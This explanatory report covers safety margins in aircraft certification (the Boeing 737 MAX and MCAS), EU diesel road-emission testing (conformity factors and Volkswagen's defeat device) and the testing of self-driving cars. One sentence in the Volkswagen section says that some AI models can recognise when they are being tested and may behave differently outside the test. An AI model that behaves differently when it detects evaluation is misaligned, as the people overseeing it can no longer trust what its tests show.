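The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. In 2015, a Boeing employee who reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single failure. After a test flight in June 2016, a reviewer again raised concerns about false readings, but colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted those concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

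Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers.

Boeing's approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. On more than 80% of the fleet it did not work, because the software enabled it only on planes with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. It publicly blamed its supplier, although the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had tested the software in 2015 and missed the fault. The FAA held that the MAX did not need the alert to meet safety regulations, but that Boeing had to deliver it in working order once it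 was part of the approved design.

### The crashes

A mechanic had replaced the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft shortly before the accident, and the new one read about 20 degrees too high. On the flight before the crash, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognized the problem. The crew switched off power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Afterwards, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the stabilizer.

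The next day's crew faced the same fault without knowing this. While the stick shaker ran and the instruments disagreed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered nearly every push but did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft hit the sea with 189 people on board.

After that accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews to switch off the stabilizer motor if this happened and leave it off. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain only partly reversed the first stabilizer movement, and the crew later switched off the motor while the stabilizer was still out of position. They had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. Without the motor, pilots turn the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to move as speed and misalignment increase.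 Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that resistance. About half a minute before impact, the motor was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing accepted a single sensor because it had rated the failure as major, and that rating assumed pilots would respond quickly. But the false reading that activated MCAS also set off alarms that made a quick response less likely. The limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore applied to a failure that could destroy an aircraft.

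Boeing's assumption had some basis, since the first Lion Air crew brought the aircraft under control, though only after a third pilot helped. Critics of the airlines have also pointed to maintenance and training. Investigators rejected photographs that the Lion Air mechanic had offered as evidence of his repair, and the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. Yet both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. In an NTSB statement, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would. He added that the board did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations.

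The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded until November 2020. The FAA's summary of its review (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves pilots able to overcome it by pulling on the column.

### Commercial pressure

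Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a new fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. Airlines that already flew 737s would save money if their pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator sessions, and Teal called avoiding those sessions a design objective. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option.

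Several decisions were in line with this objective. In 2013 Boeing's managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an independent, computer-based check on airspeed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting minutes, emphasizing it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

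In March 2016, hours after managers had approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

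The committee's staff were investigating on behalf of Boeing's critics in Congress, and some of their evidence of pressure, such as a countdown clock in a conference room, could be found in almost any large project. The Southwest contract and the 2013 minutes are stronger evidence because they predate the crashes. They show that Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look like a small change, but not that anyone understood the danger and accepted it for money.

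### An old certificate

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to its 1967 approval of the original 737. Under the FAA's rule for changed products, a manufacturer must assess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. Other parts can keep their earlier approval, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove again that they work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the rule effective for self-contained changes. The panel also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed it.

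Boeing had carried over the angle-of-attack sensors from the previous 737. MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not call for a new assessment. But a sensor error that had been tolerable on the older aircraft could now move the stabilizer through MCAS. The panel recommended that manufacturers also examine any existing parts that can affect a new or changed system.

FAA guidance on when a design has changed enough to need a new certificate focused on large structural alterations. It did not count new software or a new role for the crew as a substantial change. That made it easy to treat MCAS as a detail, even though Boeing was using the stabilizer for a new purpose, to change how heavy the control column felt.

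### Review by Boeing's own staff

The FAA also delegated much of the certification work to employees whose salaries Boeing paid. Most aviation authorities delegate because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. On the MAX, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft.

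The House committee found that at least four of these delegated employees knew about the 10-second test, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. It acknowledged that not every failure to pass on information broke a rule. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. The FAA relied on people who could report a problem but often had no duty to, and some of them feared the consequences.

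### The exemption from modern crew alerts

Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without one. FAA rules would have required the MAX to meet newer standards for crew alerts, but the agency granted an exception to parts of those standards after Boeing argued that complying would be impractical and expensive.

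In December 2020, after the crashes, Congress passed a law that would bar the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after two years. Boeing had not yet obtained certification for two versions of the MAX, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10. In December 2022, a few days before the deadline, Congress voted to exempt aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 law. In return, it required every MAX to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Aircraft already in service must have both within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

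Boeing argued that pilots would be safer with the same alerts on every MAX, because many would fly more than one version and might confuse two sets of procedures. It also said it might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress kept the deadline. Relatives of the crash victims and the American Airlines pilots' union opposed the exemption. They argued that crews needed help with the kind of confusion that had preceded the crashes, and that Boeing had already had enough time.

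Neither side could prove that its option was safer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said only that a modern system "may have helped" the two crews. The NTSB wanted better tools for diagnosing failures, but its example was an Airbus A330 that crashed in 2009. That aircraft had a central display, but the messages had not led the crew to the right procedure. Boeing's argument for uniformity was reasonable for pilots who switch between versions, but it would also apply to every later version, so an old design could keep its exemption for as long as it sold. The two improvements address the fault that occurred in the crashes and, unlike the original deadline, apply to aircraft already in service.

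### Oversight since 2024

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident was unrelated to MCAS, but it led the FAA to send more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limit production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month.

The agency began to relax these controls in 2025. It renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June. From late September it again let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This let the agency compare Boeing's inspections with its own before giving up more control. In October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month.

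In September 2025, the FAA also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations in the months around the Alaska Airlines accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with authority delegated by the FAA to approve a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

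## Diesel cars: a road limit set above the legal limit

Boeing's simulator test left out the alarms that pilots would face in a real malfunction. Europe's emissions test for cars had a similar weakness, because it took place in a laboratory and diesel cars emitted far more on the road. In 2017 the European Union (EU) added a road test that at first let cars emit more than twice the legal limit. The EU has since cut the allowance to 10% above the limit.

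### The laboratory and the road

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that form when fuel burns at high temperatures. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, is a health concern in cities. Road transport produced about 40% of the EU's NOx in 2017, and diesel vehicles produced about 80% of that share, according to European Parliament amendments in FragDenStaat's *Four-column table for the first trilogue* (2020).

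Manufacturers need official approval for each type of car before they can sell it. EU law once allowed diesel cars to emit 500 mg of NOx per kilometre. The Euro 6 standard allows 80 mg. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, dates Euro 6 from 2014, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments had put the 80 mg limit into law in 2007.

Until 2017 the approval test used the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that a car follows on rollers. Engineers knew the sequence and could tune the exhaust treatment to it, so a car could pass even if the treatment worked poorly at other speeds, under heavier loads or in colder air.

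The rules also let a car reduce its exhaust treatment to protect the engine. Dornoff (2022) explains in *Euro 6e* that manufacturers may do this only to prevent sudden and irreparable damage, because it usually raises emissions. Software that does it outside the approved conditions counts as a defeat device, which is illegal.

The JRC combined existing road tests of 36 Euro 6 diesel vehicles, covering 234 trips. Median emissions were about four times the limit (about 320 mg/km), according to a Commission document reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)208* (2019). Although the data came from separate tests, the gap was too wide to blame on a few bad cars. The Commission already knew that laboratory results were a poor guide to emissions on the road, and in January 2011 it had set up a working group on a road test.

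### Volkswagen's defeat device

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognize the official test. The software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the full emission controls only when the pattern matched a test. The agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for NOx on the road. This figure is not comparable with the JRC's median because it is a worst case and the US limit was stricter than the European one.

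*Case C-873/19 Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, a commentary on a later lawsuit, describes a European example. The engine software in a diesel Golf Plus had one mode for the approval test and another for ordinary driving.

A car tuned to the laboratory cycle emits more on the road because the conditions are different. Volkswagen's cars could emit more even under similar conditions when their software detected no test. A more demanding laboratory cycle would help with the first problem, but a product that can recognize when it is being tested, as some AI models can, may still behave differently outside the test. Testing cars on real roads makes both problems harder to hide.

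### The conformity factor

In the new Real Driving Emissions test, a technician attaches a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) to the exhaust and drives the car on public roads. The Commission could write the test procedure without Parliament if a committee of member states approved it. According to *EU*, DieselNet's guide to the rules, the committee voted on the road limits in October 2015, the month after the accusations against Volkswagen.

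*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) set each road limit by multiplying the Euro 6 limit by a "conformity factor". With a factor of 2.1, a diesel car could emit 168 mg/km on the road and still pass, although the Euro 6 limit was 80 mg/km. The factors in the table come from DieselNet, and the dates come from Dornoff and from *Light-duty vehicles* by AECC, an association of catalyst makers.

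| Stage | Factor | Road limit, mg/km | New models from | All new cars from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2.1 | 168 | September 2017 | September 2019 |
| Euro 6d, as first adopted | 1.5 | 120 | Planned for January 2020 | Never applied |
| Euro 6d, as applied | 1.43 | 114.4 | January 2020 | January 2021 |
| Euro 6e | 1.10 | 88 | September 2023 | September 2024 |

The factor of 2.1 was optional. A manufacturer had to request it, and the car's certificate had to record its use.

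The EU's road limit of 168 mg/km was more than double the figure in the 2007 law, but it applied to a harder test. It was strict compared with actual emissions, at a little over half of what the median diesel in the JRC's data emitted. Before 2017 there was no road limit, so even a car that emitted 320 mg/km on the road did not exceed one. DieselNet credits the new test with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust exhaust treatment and with greatly improving compliance.

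### Instrument error and time to adapt

The Commission gave two reasons for the factor. Portable instruments are less certain than laboratory ones, and manufacturers needed time to adapt to the road test. Its own figures make it possible to separate the two. The later factor of 1.5 consisted of the limit itself plus a margin of 0.5 for the instruments. The other 0.6 in the factor of 2.1 was therefore the temporary allowance for manufacturers:

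- The legal limit was 80 mg/km.
- The allowance for instrument error was 0.5 × 80 = 40 mg/km.
- The allowance for time to adapt was 0.6 × 80 = 48 mg/km.

More than half of the 88 mg/km added to the limit thus had nothing to do with measurement.

Even the allowance for instrument error favoured the manufacturers, whereas the 2% rule in Appendix K made uncertainty count against the owners of nuclear plants. If an instrument can read 50% too high, a car that emits exactly 80 mg/km may produce a reading of 120. Raising the limit to 120 avoids failing that car unfairly, but it also passes a car that really emits 120 whenever the instrument is accurate. If the instrument can also read 50% too low, regulators would have to reject any reading above 40 to be sure of catching every car that emits more than 80.

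A tolerance for measurement error can become a higher limit, because manufacturers know the tolerance in advance and can design a car to use it. A tester who gets a reading of 115 cannot tell whether the instrument or the car is responsible for the excess.

Manufacturers still had a reason to keep a margin of their own, because a car had to stay below the road limit on every valid test trip throughout its normal life, including trips with steep hills or heavy traffic. A cautious manufacturer would therefore aim for average emissions well below that limit, but it could measure its margin from 168 or 120 instead of 80.

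The two allowances also rested on different evidence. The JRC repeatedly compared portable instruments with laboratory ones. According to DieselNet, the JRC's 2020 assessment suggested a margin of 0.32 and its 2021 assessment suggested 0.23. The Commission cited both reports when it cut the margin to 0.10, or 8 mg/km, in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023). It changed how results were calculated at the same time, so the drop from 40 to 8 mg/km does not prove that the original allowance was five times too large.

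To work out how much leeway carmakers needed while they adapted, the Commission had asked the industry what its cars emitted and how much they could improve. It received four replies, but only two contained useful data, one from the catalyst makers' association and one from a large parts supplier. Carmakers would benefit from a looser limit, but no individual carmaker supplied information, despite a written request and several oral ones.

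They did have a practical argument. Engineers need years to redesign a car, and until 2017 approval had depended on the laboratory result. An immediate road limit of 80 mg/km could have kept many diesel models off the market. But the 80 mg/km limit had been law for ten years by then, and the Commission had been working on a road test for more than six.

### The cities' lawsuit

Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's General Court to annul the road limits, arguing that the Commission had no right to adopt limits looser than Euro 6's. Anne Hidalgo, the mayor of Paris at the time, had called the factor a "license to pollute", according to BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling*. She also said that carmakers and industrial lobbies had been able to dictate the rules for too long.

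The General Court of the European Union ruled for the cities on 13 December 2018. According to its *Press Release No 198/18* (2018), the Commission could decide how to test cars, but only the legislators could change the NOx limit, because it was an essential element of the 2007 law. That law also required cars to meet the limit in real driving. The judges accepted that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but found this difference so large that nobody could know whether a car met Euro 6.

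The court annulled the NOx limits but left the rest of the road test in place. To avoid a legal gap, it kept those limits in effect for up to twelve months after the appeal deadline passed or an appeal failed.

In June 2019 the Commission asked Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, to put the same factors into law. The Commission argued that manufacturers had already designed cars around them. It also saw no need for an impact assessment because, in its view, the factors had "no impact on the existing emission limits". The central dispute was whether 168 mg/km on the road was a way of checking the 80 mg/km limit, as the Commission held, or a different limit, as the General Court held.

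The legislators could not agree either, and were still deadlocked in April 2021. In September 2020 Parliament had voted to end the factor by 30 September 2022, after which testers would compare the raw road result with the legal limit. The Council of the European Union replied that the instruments were still inaccurate and that ending the factor without scientific evidence would be inappropriate. Officials chairing the Council's talks also warned that losing the factors could seriously damage legal certainty.

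Germany, Hungary and the Commission had meanwhile appealed, and on 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the judgment aside because the cities had no right to sue. A city can challenge an EU regulation of this kind only if the regulation directly affects its legal position. The General Court had thought that the regulation stopped the cities from keeping cars that passed the road test off their streets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022), however, vehicle approval rules govern access to the market, and cities remain free to restrict local traffic to protect the environment. The factor therefore did not directly concern them.

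The cities lost the case but learned that they still had the power they feared losing. The annulment never took effect, and the Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission was entitled to raise the limit.

### The margin in force and Euro 7

The current factor is 1.10, which Euro 6e renamed the "PEMS margin". The 2023 regulation formally returned the road limit to 80 mg/km by requiring the final road result to stay within the Euro 6 limit, but the margin still lets a measured value of up to 88 mg/km pass. Holders of existing approvals did not have to retest their models for Euro 6e if they declared that the cars complied.

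Dornoff notes that, besides this margin, the road test accepted emissions 60% higher when the air was between 30°C and 35°C. Combined with the factor of 1.10, this let a car emit about 141 mg/km at those temperatures. The next stage, Euro 6e-bis, removed the temperature allowance for new models in January 2025 and for all new cars a year later. It also requires cars to signal when they have reduced their exhaust treatment to protect the engine, so that an independent tester can check whether a high reading has an approved explanation.

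Euro 7 applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars and vans a year later, according to To Vima's *EU Euro 7 emissions rules set new limits for vehicles*. It leaves the NOx limit for diesel cars at 80 mg/km. The ICCT, the clean-transport research group that published Dornoff's paper, had wanted 30 mg/km. For the road test, the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, refer to a United Nations regulation. DieselNet says this regulation has the same margins as Euro 6e, so a measured value of 88 mg/km will still pass.

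The Commission had proposed tougher test conditions for Euro 7. Several governments objected that the cost would be too high for the environmental benefit, and the Council of the European Union went back to the Euro 6e tests in a compromise text. Carmakers had argued that the tougher tests would add hundreds of euros to the price of a car, as Autocar's *Win for car lobby as softened Euro 7 rules pass crucial stage* reported.

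Euro 7 has stricter rules for cars after approval. Cars must meet the limits for up to 160,000 km or eight years, compared with 100,000 km or five years for checks under Euro 6. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) also requires sensors that monitor exhaust emissions continuously and warn the driver when the engine or its pollution controls need repair. It bans any device or strategy that makes a non-compliant car appear compliant or falsifies a test result.

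## Self-driving cars: safety drivers, test miles and exemptions

The diesel rules gave testers a number to check, but no American standard specified how well a self-driving car had to drive when Uber tested its cars on public roads in Arizona in 2018. Uber therefore chose its own safety margin, and had already cut it in several places when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe on 18 March. Robotaxi companies have since driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and regulators have begun to exempt some of their vehicles from rules written for human drivers.

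### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before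 impact.

The software did nothing for the next second, as it was designed to. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone had been streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically. Uber had the system switch off whenever its own software was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham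 Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

Uber's replacement was weaker. It limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9 on that road. If avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than the software allowed, the software waited one second before acting. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms might have made the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

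After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe. Braking at the software's maximum for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the car's speed by about 19 mph, but Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, which would have lowered that reduction to about 8 mph. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

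The third safeguard was a second person in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for the driver, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. The second person could also spot hazards and notice if the driver stopped paying attention. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

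Uber had technical reasons for the first two changes, while the third mainly allowed it to test more cars with the same staff. All three made Uber rely more on the remaining operator, much as Boeing's design relied on its pilots to respond quickly. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. But research on automation consistently finds that people are poor at watching for rare failures, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable.

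Uber also had evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car videos. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also criticized the lack of outside checks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, had no required standard for automatic braking or self-driving systems, so Uber could switch off Volvo's automatic braking without a waiver. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety assessments, but these were voluntary and did not need its approval.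 Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car with a person inside.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority, so Volvo's system could stay on. It had also removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, although the cars were now slower. Uber overcame the technical obstacles in nine months, so it might have been able to keep Volvo's safeguard in the first place by starting testing later.

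### How many miles would be enough?

Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, a total of roughly 560,000 miles. Whether that is a lot depends on how rarely human drivers kill someone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose that a car has a chance *r* of a fatal failure in each mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. A tester who wants to show that the rate is below *r* needs a failure-free run so long that a car with a rate of *r* would be unlikely to achieve it. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%. Writing the confidence as *C* and setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives:

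*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

With *C* at 0.95, the numerator is about 3.0. Dividing it by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. By the same formula, Uber's 560,000 miles could show only that the death rate was below about 535 per 100 million miles, or some 490 times the human rate. Even that would overstate the evidence for the cars' safety, because operators were there to intervene.

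The 275 million and 11 billion miles in the table below are Kalra and Paddock's results, and the other distances follow from the same statistics. The last column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| What the test should show | Miles needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| No more deaths per mile than human drivers, 50% confidence | 64 million | 3 |
| The same, 95% confidence | 275 million | 12.5 |
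| The same, 99% confidence | 422 million | 19 |
| The same, 95% confidence, if one death occurs during the test | 435 million | 20 |
| At most half the human death rate, 95% confidence | 550 million | 25 |
| A rate below the human one, if the cars are really 20% safer (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | about 500 |

Accepting a lower confidence level can reduce a safety margin. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. Lowering the level from 95% to 50% would cut the required test distance by more than three quarters without making the car any safer.

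The formula simplifies by assuming that every mile carries the same risk and that a failure in one mile does not make another more likely. In practice, a mile in fog is riskier than a mile in sunshine, and a software fault shared by a whole fleet can affect many cars on the same day. The test miles must also resemble the miles the cars will drive later. The human benchmark changes too. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

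Software updates are a more basic problem, because a failure-free record is evidence about the version that produced it. If a developer replaces that version after 100 million miles, the old miles count towards the new version only if the update has not made the car more dangerous, which is one of the things the test was supposed to establish. Restarting the count after every update would make the test impossible to finish, but carrying all the miles forward could hide a new fault. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot programmes. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then, and wanted regulations that could change as evidence accumulated.

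### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has collected far more evidence than Uber did. It reports over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that rate, its fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars would need more than twelve years, and they considered it impractical to drive that far before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo has done most of its driving while already operating a service.

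The comparison covers metropolitan Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in these areas, and it counts its own crashes regardless of fault. By this estimate, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or 841 fewer, which implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

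The figure for serious crashes is less precise because it depends on very few events. Waymo's dashboard for the period up to March 2026 showed 47 fewer serious crashes, or 94%, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is probably between 82% and 99%.

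Deaths are even rarer, with about three expected in 270 million miles at the 2013 national rate. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the formula, but the formula requires that there be no deaths, which is harder to achieve when crashes are counted regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting one such death raises the required distance to at least 435 million miles. Waymo's record therefore supports a much stronger conclusion about injuries than about deaths.

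Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed, that the reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated on part of it and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. Analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results may not hold in a new city or in worse weather, and Waymo already operates in more cities than the comparison covers.

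The running total can also hide the effect of a bad update. If new software had doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes during the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Separate results for each major software version would reveal such a change sooner. It is somewhat reassuring that the results have changed little. Waymo found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians over its first 56.7 million miles and 93% fewer over its first 220 million.

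Crash totals also miss dangerous behaviour that seldom leads to a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin had reported further violations after an earlier software fix. Illegally passing a school bus endangers children, but the car usually hits nobody, so most violations would not appear in crash totals. In May 2025 Waymo had recalled software in about 1,200 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Both recalls updated software that the cars were already using to carry passengers.

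### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). NHTSA made inquiries within days, after videos showed some of the cars braking suddenly or driving in the wrong lane. The company was also under commercial pressure. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2025 that the service would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026.

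Tesla has since removed the monitors from part of its fleet and counts its driverless miles from January 2026. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives Tesla's own total as more than 3.11 million miles by mid-October, with no injuries. That total excludes miles with monitors and miles in test cars with human drivers.

By the formula, 95% confidence that a service beats the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles requires 3.9 million injury-free miles. Tesla's 3.11 million give about 91%. The human rate implied by Waymo's comparison is much higher, at about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles, partly because city streets have more crashes than highways. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 12 injury crashes over Tesla's distance, so a record of zero would be impressive. But Tesla limits the service to slow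 streets in small areas, where injuries should be less common, and nobody has published a human baseline for those streets. The distance is also far too short to show anything about deaths.

Test miles driven with a safety driver could not have settled whether it was safe to remove the driver, because a driver who stops the car in time prevents the crash that would have revealed the fault. Developers try to correct for this by estimating afterwards what the car would have done without the intervention, but the estimate depends on their simulation.

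By the autumn of 2026 Tesla had filed 43 robotaxi crash reports with NHTSA, up from 22 in July. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, argues that crashes have increased faster than miles. The rise in reports alone does not prove this, because the fleet also grew. Most of the crashes were minor. The median speed just before impact was 1 mph, and according to some reports, other drivers hit a stopped Tesla.

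Robotaxis with no driver inside may still be driven by people remotely at times. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, citing an analysis by the website Electrek, describes five collisions that happened after a remote operator took over a Tesla robotaxi. In one, the operator drove it over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Remote operators step in when a car is already stuck, so these crashes do not prove that they drive worse than the software. Tesla does not disclose how often they intervene, so their crash rate cannot be calculated. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the software and had never driven a car on the road. It has a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but said it had used this only in training.

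### Exemptions from vehicle standards

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA may check afterwards. Some of these standards assume a human driver and cover parts such as brake pedals and rear-view mirrors. Waymo avoids conflict with these standards by adding its technology to conventional cars. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel and pedals has had to show that the standards do not apply to its design or ask for an exemption.

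Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations sets out how a manufacturer can apply for an exemption from safety standards. The manufacturer can argue, for instance, that its vehicle would be at least as safe overall as one that complies. As of 2025, the law limited a large manufacturer to selling 2,500 exempt vehicles in any twelve months, and an exemption lasted two years unless NHTSA renewed it. In June 2025 the agency said it would simplify the process so that it could decide on applications within months instead of years.

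The cap limits how many people a mistaken exemption can endanger before evidence of the vehicle's safety is available, but it also slows the collection of that evidence. If each of 2,500 robotaxis drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would need a little over two years to cover 275 million miles. At the death rate for human driving, about three people would die in crashes over that distance. Manufacturers argue that the cap is too low to justify a production line for a purpose-built vehicle.

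In August 2026 NHTSA granted Amazon's Zoox an exemption to charge for rides in Las Vegas in vehicles without steering wheels. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) calls the exemption the first of its kind. The agency is also rewriting the standards for parts such as brake pedals and mirrors, to remove what it calls "unnecessary barriers" to purpose-built robotaxis. This argument is reasonable for mirrors, since a computer that sees through cameras doesn't use them.

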